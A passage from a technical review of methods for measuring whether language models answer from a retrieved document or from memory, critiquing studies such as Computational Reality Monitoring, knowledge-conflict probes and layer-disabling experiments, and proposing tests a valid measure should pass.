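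It is unclear how much of this comes from Qwen3-0.6B's internals. The model scored only 44.8% when prompted to judge the answers itself, but the classifier also had labelled training data and a separate embedding model that compared the answer with the document. A classifier trained on the embedding similarities alone would be a useful baseline. The attention used to select chunks for comparison also isn't limited to the document. In Tan and colleagues' published example, the first chunk is the instruction to answer from the context, so the complaint in *FACTUM* about mixing in instructions applies here.

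The test data were probably easier than real data. Tan and colleagues labelled answers automatically and kept only those where at least one of two language-model judges agreed with the label. This removed 1,148 of the original 3,000 answers, likely including many borderline cases. Computing the scores was also slow for such a small model, averaging 42 seconds per example on one graphics processor, partly because the parametric score applies the output step around every feed-forward block. Tan and colleagues suggest that using only late layers might be enough.

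Tan and colleagues assume that a supported answer should depend on the document in any model, so one model's internal signals can replace another's. But as with LUMINA's separate scorers, the scores describe how Qwen3-0.6B processes the answer, not how GPT-4.1 mini produced it.

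## Measuring how far the context moves the hidden state

Lookback Lens, ReDeEP and FACTUM score a single run of the model. Displacement measures go back to comparison runs. They run the model with and without the context and subtract one hidden state from the other at every layer:

$$d_l = h_l^{c} - h_l^{0}$$

Here $h_l^{c}$ and $h_l^{0}$ are the hidden states after layer $l$ with and without the context, usually at the last token of the prompt. The displacement $d_l$ contains thousands of numbers, so researchers summarise it by its length or by its projection onto a chosen direction $v$, a vector of length 1.

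Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the document moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 5). The displacement is (3, 4), and its length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If the chosen direction $v$ is (1, 0), the projection is $3\times1+4\times0=3$. A second document that moves the state by (−3, 4) gives the same length, because length does not depend on direction, but the projection is −3. The projection leaves out any movement at right angles to $v$, so a displacement of (3, 400) would also have a projection of 3.

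Neither summary uses the model's output step, so both avoid the logit lens's trouble with early layers. But a displacement doesn't translate into words, so it shows that the state moved but not what the move means.

### Useless documents can cause the largest shifts

A large displacement may suggest that the model relied little on the document. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B questions with a relevant document, a misleading document on a similar subject, a random document or no document. Random documents often moved the final hidden state furthest.

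The models were often about to decline to answer. Given a random document, Gemma declined 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer unaided. The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, declined only 3.8% of the questions that it could answer unaided, and its hidden state shifted much less.

Relevant documents moved the state much less, even on questions that the model had got wrong without one. Yeh and Li conclude that these documents often fail to influence the model when it most needs them. But Gemma answered 65.2% of those trivia questions correctly once it had a relevant document, so many answers changed from wrong to right even though the state moved little. The shift is measured at the last prompt token, so, like other comparisons made there, it may miss a difference that appears later in the answer.

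The same point affects their layer profiles. In Llama 4, the states with relevant documents moved towards the no-document states after layer 35 and were close to them by layer 46. Yeh and Li take this as a sign that memory dominates in late layers. But late layers also prepare the next token, so the states may have been close only because both runs were about to start an answer.

### Computational Reality Monitoring

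Yu and colleagues use projections in Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), the method behind the AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 described earlier. The name comes from a psychological theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from things they imagined. They tested nine versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 as follows:

1. Take 250 Wikipedia passages from a dataset called WikiMIA. Half have the label "member", meaning that they were probably in the model's training data.
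2. Ask the model to continue each passage, with and without the full passage as context, and subtract the hidden states at the last token.
3. At each layer, use 100 of the passages to find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the displacements vary most.
4. Project every passage's displacement onto that direction. The result is the latent trajectory shift, $\mathrm{LTS}_l = \langle h_l^{c}-h_l^{0},\, v_l\rangle$.
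5. Train a logistic regression on the shifts from 10 to 23 layers to predict the labels, and test it on passages left out of that training.

The likelihood scores that reached only 0.55 to 0.60 were not trained on labelled data, so they are a weak baseline for CRM. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the final hidden state of the passage alone, with no comparison run. It averaged 0.762 across the nine models, against 0.836 for CRM, but beat CRM on both Llama models. The comparison run therefore seems to help with Mistral and Qwen, but by much less than CRM's lead over the likelihood scores.

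CRM also worked when the task was to summarise the passage or answer a question about it, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.97. These results give more reason to doubt that a comparison run is needed. In the published prompts, the version without context is "Summarize the above text in one sentence", with no text above it. That prompt and its hidden state are the same for every passage. Subtracting the same vector from every state can't help to separate the passages along a given direction.

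A classifier that used the length of the displacement at each layer did nearly as well as projection, averaging an AUROC of 0.812 and beating CRM on four of the nine models. But length was more sensitive to topic. When Yu and colleagues paired members with non-members on similar topics, the AUROC for length on Mistral fell from 0.929 to 0.580, while CRM still reached 0.842.

They interpreted the principal components by applying the model's output matrix to them. At layer 40 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the top words included "Unfortunately", "regret" and "sorry". They interpret these words as a signal of uncertainty about the source. The words could also mean that the model was about to apologise for missing information, which would fit what Yeh and Li found.

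### Choosing the direction with labels

The direction along which displacements vary most need not be the one that separates members from non-members. Yu and colleagues therefore tried a labelled direction, which is the members' average displacement minus the non-members' average, scaled to length 1. It raised the AUROC on all three models they tested:

| Model | First principal component | Labelled direction |
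|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.825 | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.947 | 0.974 |

These gains are probably overestimates. The 100 passages used to compute the direction are also among the 250 that the classifier scores, so labels from the test passages influence the features. This matters little for the principal component, which is computed without labels. With the labelled direction, each member used to compute the members' average shifts that average towards itself, so its projection tends to be higher.

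The effect can be large when a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Suppose the displacements are pure noise in 4,096 independent dimensions, and the 100 calibration passages include 50 members. The labelled direction would separate members from non-members almost perfectly in those 100 passages but do no better than chance on the other 150, giving an overall AUROC of about 0.82. Real hidden states vary along fewer independent directions, so the actual inflation should be smaller.

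Yu and colleagues ran a check with shuffled labels, which brought the AUROC back to about 0.5, but they left the features unchanged, so the check could not detect this problem. Some of Mistral's gain may still be real, because its fifth principal component reached 0.963 without using labels to set the direction. That figure is slightly inflated, though, because it is the best of seven components on the same data.

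### Two results for Llama

Llama-3.1-8B has an AUROC of 0.778 in the paper's main results and 0.957 in the table above. The number of layers doesn't seem to explain the difference. The main result uses 12 layers and the higher one uses all 32, but another table in the paper reports the same 0.957 with 11 layers. The paper also incorrectly states that the two sets of results match.

CRM's lead over other methods depends on which of its figures are used. Yu and colleagues report a mean of 0.910 for CRM on three models, compared with 0.859 for a logit-lens version and 0.818 for attention to the context. If CRM's figures for those models are taken from the main results instead, its mean falls to 0.866, almost level with the logit lens. A fourth method, which used gradients, scored exactly 0.500 on every model, which looks more like a failed calculation than a weak signal.

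### Layer profiles

Yu and colleagues also tested each layer separately, using only 50 passages to save computing time. They describe two peaks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a single early or middle peak in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, and a scattered late signal in Llama. The last column of the table gives the best single layer in a separate test on all 250 passages.

| Model | Best layer, 50 passages | Worst layer, 50 passages | Best single layer, 250 passages |
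|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.843 (layers 6 and 21) | 0.258 (layer 27) | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.902 (layer 10) | 0.273 (layer 1) | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 (layer 18) | 0.273 (layer 28) | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.753 (layer 28) | 0.313 (layer 7) | 0.677 |

The peaks are lower with more passages, as we would expect when each peak is the best of 28 to 48 noisy results. With 25 passages in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08. The two tests may also have used different features, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller test used one projection per layer or many.

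Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's low score of 0.258 at layer 27 reflects active suppression of the signal. But if the layer had erased the information, a classifier should score about 0.5. A score far below that means that a pattern in the training passages reversed in the test passages, which can easily happen with 50 examples. It is plausible that the signal doesn't simply grow with depth, but there is too little data to support a separate pattern for each architecture.

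### Noise and patching

To test whether the layers they had identified carry the signal, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states at every position, in both runs, and measured the change in AUROC. Noise in layers 4–8 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered AUROC by about 0.4. The effect was at most 0.054 in layers 19–23 of the same model, 0.045 in layers 14–22 of Mistral and 0.021 in layers 25–31 of Llama. Llama's drop is about the size of the variation between test folds (0.019).

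Adding noise to the control layers, roughly the first eight, lowered the AUROC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models. For Llama and Mistral, this drop was far larger than the one from adding noise to the layers under test. That is expected, because early noise corrupts the input to every later layer. A more useful control would add noise to other blocks at a similar depth to the layers under test.

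Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one run of the model with the corresponding state from another. Yu and colleagues ran the model with and without the context, then replaced the last token's state in the first run with its state from the second, one layer at a time. The AUROC changed by less than 0.01. Patching only the last token leaves the states at the document's tokens intact, so attention heads in later layers can copy the document's information to the last token again.

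The larger limitation is that all these experiments measure how well a classifier predicts the label. They don't measure whether the model's answer changed, so they can't show which layers made the model use the document or its own memory.

### Training data or date

Yu and colleagues state that CRM is meant to detect whether the document was probably in the training data, not whether a particular answer came from memory. The model can answer from memory even when the document is new. For example, a model given a new article about Kilimanjaro might already have learned where the mountain is from thousands of other pages.

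It is unclear whether CRM detects even training data, because the two groups in WikiMIA also differ by date. Yu and colleagues report a gap of less than a year between the last members and the first non-members, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports six years, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after January 2023.

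Das and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in each passage, without running a language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2% at the same false-alarm rate. The classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.914 on BookMIA, where the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later. Publication date could therefore explain CRM's AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA.

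This doesn't prove that CRM uses the date, but it could, because hidden states encode the words of a passage and a classifier trained on labels will use whatever separates the groups. Yu and colleagues should have tested a word-only classifier on their own 250 passages.

The problem is common in this field. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied similar checks to recent text and image datasets and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared detectors on data with and without such differences. The largest change in AUROC ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 depending on the method. Some scores rose while others fell, so no standard correction would recover CRM's true performance.

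On another dataset, MIMIR, CRM's AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.55. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIMIR, whose members and non-members come from the training and test parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Each comparison stays within one source. Yu and colleagues attribute CRM's low AUROC to members and non-members coming from different collections of text, but that should make the groups easier to separate. Their explanation also conflicts with another appendix in their paper, which describes both groups as Wikipedia articles.

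A method that detects dates would fail on MIMIR, because the two groups should have similar dates. A method that detects training data could also fail if it is tested on Llama, Mistral or Qwen. Duan and colleagues built MIMIR for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia. Llama, Mistral and Qwen may have learned from the Wikipedia articles in both groups, in which case the labels don't show which articles were in their training data.

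The date explanation looks more likely for much of the WikiMIA result, but testing these models on MIMIR can't settle the question. Pythia would be a much better test of CRM because its training data are public and the two groups are comparable. Standard methods reached at most 0.579 on Wikipedia articles with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, so a clearly higher score from CRM would be good evidence that it detects training data.

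### A prototype audit server

Yu and colleagues also built a server that receives a document and a question, runs Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with and without the document, and returns the projection at each of the model's 48 layers. The server compares each projection with the average over the 100 calibration passages and flags those more than two standard deviations away. They report an average response time of 238 milliseconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and argue that the server could screen requests before the model answers.

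The reported setup is inconsistent because the model's 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, need about 28 GB and would not fit in the laptop's memory.

The alarm also differs from the classifier that produced the AUROCs. It flags unusually high or low projections, and both members and non-members contribute to the average. In a test on 100 requests, 50 of them with member passages, it flagged 12, so it missed at least 38 of the 50. Yu and colleagues call the server a proof of concept and warn that the threshold may not transfer to other documents.

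### Other geometric measures

*LLM Microscope* measures how much of the preceding text someone can recover from one token's hidden states. It combines the states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trains a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier words from it. The contextualisation score is the reconstruction loss,

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

so a lower score means that the token holds more recoverable context. Punctuation and words such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. Because the method pools all the layers, it gives no layer profile. It also measures what a trained decoder can recover, not what the model uses.

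The paper supports its findings by deleting such words from test questions. Removing punctuation and common function words lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 0.430 to 0.351. Removing only the words that GPT-4o labeled safe to delete lowered it to 0.403. These drops show that the model's accuracy depends on the words being there, but not that the words store context, because deleting them also makes the questions less like ordinary text, which could also lower accuracy.

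The utilisation rate does give a value for each layer. Fabian (2026), in *Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging*, adapts it from a method for imaging the movement of water in the brain. It averages the numbers in each hidden state and rescales the averages within each layer. It then compares how much they change between neighbouring tokens, $J_{\mathrm{token}}$, and between neighbouring layers, $J_{\mathrm{layer}}$:

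$$U_l = \text{average over tokens of } \frac{J_{\mathrm{token}}}{J_{\mathrm{token}}+J_{\mathrm{layer}}}$$

In a 24-layer GPT-2, the rate was 12% at the first layer, 55% at layer 13 and under 2% at the last. These rates don't measure context use. There is no comparison run, and neighbouring tokens are different words, so they would differ even in a model with no attention heads. Averaging also discards most of the hidden state. For example, (1, −1) and (5, −5) both become 0.

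Fabian tested the utilisation rate by removing layers with low values and briefly retraining the rest. Keeping 12 layers raised the model's prediction loss by 19.1%, and keeping three raised it by 18.7%. This suggests GPT-2 can lose many layers and partly recover with retraining. Without a test that removes random layers, the results don't show that the rate picks the right layers to remove.

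## Checking a measure on cases where the model's source is known

Publication dates could explain CRM's results, and difficulty could explain LUMINA's success on one of the four tests it passed. Neither study had direct evidence of which source the model used for a particular answer. A more convincing check uses questions whose answers reveal their source.

### Building the test cases

The usual recipe has three steps:

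1. Ask the model a question without a document, and keep the question only if the answer is correct.
2. Write a document that gives a different answer.
3. Ask again with the document in the prompt, and record which answer the model gives.

If the model answers "Tanzania" in step 1, the Kilimanjaro question stays in the test. When the document then names Peru, "Peru" counts as a context answer and "Tanzania" as a memory answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) adds a third label for answers that match neither, such as "Kenya". Such answers can be common. In one experiment in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer 25.5% of the time.

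Skipping step 1 can make a model that can't recall a fact look as if it favors the document over its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradicted known facts. When the prompt named the wrong author of a book, the smaller models almost never gave the right one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors without the false statement either, so their wrong answers aren't evidence that they favored the context.

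One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, though. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) asks each model for a single answer letter, and some of its questions have only two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would get 80% of such questions right, and a quarter of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer to several rewordings and also rejects the alternative. This should also remove many questions on which the training data disagree, a problem that *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls intra-memory conflict. Such disagreement is most likely for facts that change over time or that people dispute.

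String matching is enough to label short answers. Another model can judge longer ones, but what it learned in training can bias its labels when a document contradicts that knowledge, and the test depends on those cases. In a check of 50 examples, Sun, Bai and Dredze measured agreement beyond chance at 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case, GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because the answer repeated a document's dangerous advice about toothache, although the task was to answer from the document.

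### What a valid measure should show

A measure can separate "Peru" answers from "Tanzania" answers without measuring where they came from. A program that searched the document for the answer would label every conflict case correctly. ReDeEP's external score might also do well, because it compares the answer with the document. Three controls help rule this out: an irrelevant document, a document that repeats what the model knows, and an unknown fact that only the document supplies.

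The table gives made-up probabilities for these cases. The gap, Bouke's measure, is the change in the answer's log-probability when the document is added. Mount Lark is invented, so the model can't have learned where it is.

| Question and document | Answer | Probability with document | Probability without | Gap | A valid measure of dependence on the document should be |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
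| Kilimanjaro; document says Peru | Peru | 0.80 | 0.001 | 6.7 | high |
| Kilimanjaro; document says Peru | Tanzania | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.3 | low |
| Kilimanjaro; paragraph on medieval poetry | Tanzania | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.6 | low |
| Kilimanjaro; document says Tanzania | Tanzania | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 | low |
| Mount Lark; document says Tanzania | Tanzania | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.8 | high |

The poetry paragraph makes the model less confident, but it can't have supplied "Tanzania". A measure that counts any change as context use would get this case wrong. The length of the displacement is especially prone to this error, because random documents often moved the hidden state furthest in Yeh and Li's experiments.

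The last two rows are the most useful pair. Both answers are true, use the same word and appear in the document, but the model needed the document for only one of them. A measure of similarity between the answer and the document would score them about the same. The pair also provides the comparison missing from the evidence for ReDeEP's parametric score.

In the fourth row, we know the correct result only for measures of dependence, because we can't tell from the output whether the model copied "Tanzania" from the text or remembered it. These test sets therefore can't validate a claim about which source the model used when the text and the model's memory agree.

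### How well highlights find the context the model used

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used known-source cases to test methods that highlight the most important words in a prompt. They ran five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. In one example, the question is where Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters, and the answer from memory is "Newport". Each question appears in four settings:

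- Conflicting: one document says that the club's headquarters are in Ankara.
- Irrelevant: one document says that a wrestling company has its headquarters in Santiago.
- Double-conflicting: one document places the club in Ankara and another places it in Calgary.
- Mixed: the irrelevant document comes first and the conflicting one second.

They also reversed the order of the documents in the last two settings. In every setting, they grouped the cases by the answer the model actually gave.

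Their framework compares four methods. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank padding token and records how far the answer's score falls. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a prompt made of padding to the real one and adds up how sensitive the answer's score is to each token along the way. The attention method shows where the most influential head in the last layer attends. MechLight, their method, searches all the layers for the head that most raises the score of the model's answer relative to the competing one, and shows where that head attends.

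The table gives results for the Conflicting setting. The first column shows how much the top five highlights reduced uncertainty about whether the answer came from the document or from memory. The second column shows, for each method, the average of one divided by the answer word's position in the ranking, so 1 would mean that the answer word always came first.

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
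|---|---:|---:|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | 0.147 |

Even the best method removes only about 20% of the uncertainty, whereas simply searching the document for the answer would remove all of it. The rank scores are also less impressive than they look, because a method that ranked the answer first in a third of cases and hundredth in the rest would score 0.34. A score of 0.345 therefore doesn't imply that the answer typically ranks third.

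When the prompt contained two documents, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and feature ablation removed 17.9%. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best method overall, but it has an unfair advantage. It selects a head that favours the document's answer when the model answered from the document, and one that favours the remembered answer when the model answered from memory. MechLight therefore chooses its highlights partly by using the label they are supposed to reveal. It also can't work when the document agrees with memory, because the two candidate answers are then the same word and the difference between their scores is zero for every head.

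In long prompts with two documents, ablation and gradients also tended to favour the later document, even when the answer came from the earlier one. The attention method and MechLight tended to favour the earlier document. These biases remained when the documents swapped places, so they did not depend on the documents' content. A test that always put the answer in the second document would have made ablation look much more accurate than it is.

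The researchers also inspected 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied the document's answer but the top five highlights missed it. The highlights often fell on words such as "The", on names next to the answer, or on the question word.

### Where a conflict appears in the layers

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) used known-source cases to find the layers at which a conflict becomes detectable. Their main results come from Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, and NQSwap, a set of questions whose passages contain a wrong name in place of the correct answer. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

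The first probe classified documents as either conflicting with or supporting the model's remembered answer. Its accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise at about layer 8, reached about 90% around layers 13 and 14, and then fell slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same trend on NQSwap and two other datasets.

A second probe used only the conflicting documents and predicted whether the model would give the document's answer or its own. Its predictions improved until about layer 16 or 17. In layers 20 to 30, the hidden states were also more skewed when the model followed the document, meaning a few of their numbers were much larger than the rest. In Llama2-7B, this difference began at layer 17.

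One of the three skewness measures, the Hoyer index, shows why the size of a hidden state can miss this pattern. For a state with $n$ numbers,

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the length. The states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a length of 2, but the index is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in either the sum or the length between context and memory answers. The ratio can still differ if both quantities vary a lot between prompts but rise and fall together.

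It is less certain that the first probe detects conflict. Replacing a name can make a passage inconsistent, for example by giving a mountain in Peru Swahili-speaking guides, and the probe could be detecting that inconsistency rather than a conflict with the model's memory. The trend also appeared on ConflictQA, where a language model writes the conflicting passages, and this counts against that explanation. A direct test would swap names in passages about facts the model doesn't know. These passages can't conflict with the model's memory, so if the probe still gave a positive result, it would be detecting something else.

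The second probe peaks two or three layers after the first, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model chooses a source after it has detected the conflict. The gap is weak evidence for that order, because a peak only shows where information is easiest to read and the two probes had different tasks.

Later work supports the finding that models choose late between the document's answer and the remembered one, but it doesn't support the exact layers. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their models and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The lens might have missed an earlier separation, for the reasons Belrose and colleagues found. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that a related signal in Qwen2.5-7B peaked around layers 18 to 20 of 28. That is about two thirds of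 the way through the model, compared with about halfway for the second probe in Llama3-8B.

Shih and colleagues also revise what a successful probe can show. They used prompts in which the context agreed with the model's memory to find the direction along which hidden states differed between claims of high and low authority. They then gave models the same false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority (an "unverified rumor"). At eight layers, they swapped the two prompts' values along this direction, which changed how often the model followed the claim. They report that this closed 68% of the gap between the prompts in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. However, their formula adds the effect of swapping high authority for low to the effect of swapping low for high, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, each swap closed about 34% of the gap in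 Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

A direction learned from facts about states could also identify the authority of claims about countries, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But exchanging the values along it at any single layer barely changed which source the model followed. Exchanging them at several layers at once might have had a larger effect, but Shih and colleagues did not try that here. Still, even a near-perfect probe is not evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

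### The same model can switch sources

A known-source test also depends on the prompt, since small changes to it can reverse which source a model follows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gave five models a one-sentence document containing a false answer. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer when it saw the document straight away, when it saw the document after giving its own answer, and when the instructions specified which source to use.

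| Model | Document only | After giving its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

How well a model has learned a fact also affects how often it adopts the document's answer. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's for 95.3% of the questions on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects but only 71.7% of those on the most-viewed. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The study kept the questions they got wrong, which probably raises the overall switching rates. In a version where the prompt repeated Llama's earlier answer, the model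 adopted the false answer for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

Sun, Bai and Dredze varied the task and the plausibility of the document. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible document attributed them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a document that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the document, a contradiction made little difference.

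Repetition can also decide the outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repeating a false statement once made every Pythia model favour it in 85% to 97% of cases. Adding about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate for a small Ministral model by 38.8 percentage points.

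The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital when the prompt ended in a question and answer format, but did so 95.0% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the formatting that chat models expect, so these differences may be smaller in a normal chat.

### How a measure can pass for the wrong reason

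These shifts make it easy to build a test that a measure can pass without detecting the source. If a model follows the document 99% of the time, a set of 450 questions contains only four or five memory answers, too few to estimate an AUROC. Telling the model in half of the prompts to use its own knowledge produces more memory answers, but almost all of them then come from that half, and almost all the context answers come from the other. A probe that detected the instruction would get an excellent score but would be useless in a system where every prompt has the same instruction.

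Popularity can cause the same problem without any change of instruction. Claude's memory answers in the experiment above were mostly about well-known subjects. A score that only sorted questions into the study's three popularity groups would separate memory answers from context answers with an AUROC of about 0.71. This figure is calculated from Claude's rates and counts every answer other than the document's as a memory answer. An AUROC of 0.71 on these questions would therefore be no evidence that a measure of context use detects anything beyond how famous the subjects are.

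A probe can also succeed because the answer appears in the text itself. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) trained a probe to identify which news source or other publication a query named, and the probe worked better on the first layers than on the middle ones. The paper attributes this to the name appearing in the query's wording. It used a simple text search as a baseline to show how much of the task could be done without a model.

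### Tests to pass before using a measure

1. On questions that the model answers correctly and consistently without a document, the measure separates context answers from memory answers. The two groups have the same instructions and cover equally well-known facts.
2. It stays low when an irrelevant document changes the model's confidence but doesn't contain the answer.
3. It is higher for an unknown fact that only the document supplies than for a known fact that the document repeats, even when the answer is the same word.
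4. It gives the same verdict when two documents change places or the one containing the answer gets longer.
5. It beats baselines that use only the text or the popularity of the subject. For conflict cases, where a text search is already perfect, this comparison has to use the third test's pairs.
6. With its layers, weights and threshold fixed, it still works on a new dataset, a new wording and a different mix of plausible and implausible documents.
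7. Its results include the number of questions removed by the filter and the number of answers that matched neither source.
8. If it credits particular layers with using the document, changing those layers changes which answer the model gives.

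## Disabling layers to test where the context is read

A peak at layer 15 in a layer profile implies that the model takes something from the document around that depth, so stopping it from reading the document there should change the answer. In the Kilimanjaro prompt, "Peru" should become less likely, and the model might perhaps answer "Tanzania" instead. Researchers have disabled layers in several ways, but mostly to learn how models work or to save memory, so their results need some interpretation before they can be used to check a measure of context use.

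### Changing the earlier tokens from layer k upward

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, change the hidden states of all the tokens before the current one, but not those of the current token itself. To freeze the states, they give every layer above $k$ a copy of the states from layer $k$. In the noise version, they replace the states at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, which the layers above process as usual.

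Freezing the document's tokens at layer 16 still lets a head in layer 25 copy "Peru" from them, so an intact answer shows only that those tokens needed no further processing. Adding noise at layer 16 removes "Peru" from its position, so an intact answer means that the current token already held the information needed for the answer.

The table shows where each change stopped lowering performance. All the models have 32 layers.

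| Task and model | Freezing harmless from layer | Noise harmless from layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital cities, three models | about 15 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD, Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD, Yi-6B | 25 | never |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 30 | never |
| Single-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B | 16 | about 29 |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. The capitals test supports this best, but it gives the model no document to read, so the model only has to move "Italy" to the last token and recall "Rome". SQuAD is much closer to RAG because the answer is in a supplied paragraph, and only one of the three models fully recovered from noise on that test.

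Noise also destroys the question, the instructions and whatever the model has already written, along with the document. In news summaries, noise substantially lowered the scores of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, but losing the sentences they had already written could have lowered the scores even if the models no longer needed the article.

The random vectors can also do damage themselves. For example, when they replace the attention sink at the start of the prompt, the heads may copy noise into the current position. The noise tests in Computational Reality Monitoring have the same problem, as does the ReDeEP experiment that multiplied feed-forward outputs by ten.

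Skipping the attention blocks from layer $k$ upward avoids using random vectors. Results on capitals, SQuAD and summaries were similar to those with noise, but accuracy on arithmetic fell to chance wherever the skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token matters in arithmetic, so the model needs attention in every layer. But noise destroys the same tokens and did no harm in the last 10% of layers, so some of the damage must have another cause. One possible cause is that skipping attention also stops the current token from attending to itself.

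Their cleanest test replaces the hidden states of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when the swap was made in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in roughly the top third. The replacement is an ordinary hidden state from the same layer, so it should disturb the model much less than noise does. The same test would work for a document, by replacing the hidden states of "Peru" with those of "Chile" at each layer and finding the last layer where the answer changes.

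### Skipping a layer at earlier positions

The layer-skipping experiment by Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B is closer to freezing than to noise. They skip one layer at every position up to a chosen token and measure how much each later layer's contribution changes at the positions after it:

$$\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar{c}_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar{c}_l$ is what it adds after the skip. The paper reports the largest change across tokens and prompts. A small value is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the skip had little effect on layer $l$, because the change was small at every token, but a large value could come from a single token.

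Skipping layer 60 at the document's tokens removes only what layer 60 adds there. "Peru" is still in the residual stream from earlier layers, so a head in layer 65 can copy it. The experiment shows when the model stops preparing the document's tokens for later use, but layers after that point may still read them.

In Qwen 3 32B, for example, the early layers seemed to make little use of one another's results from earlier positions. Around layer 40 of 64, the model began to use everything those layers had stored, and a single layer moved most of it to later tokens. A measure of reading should therefore stay low until about layer 40.

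In another test, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state. This removes the information specific to that token, which shows how far into the model the token still matters. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing tokens after that had little effect. In the noise test, Llemma depended on its earlier tokens until much later in the model. This difference could come from the models or from the methods, because erasing one token leaves any copies of its information at other positions.

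### Removing a whole layer

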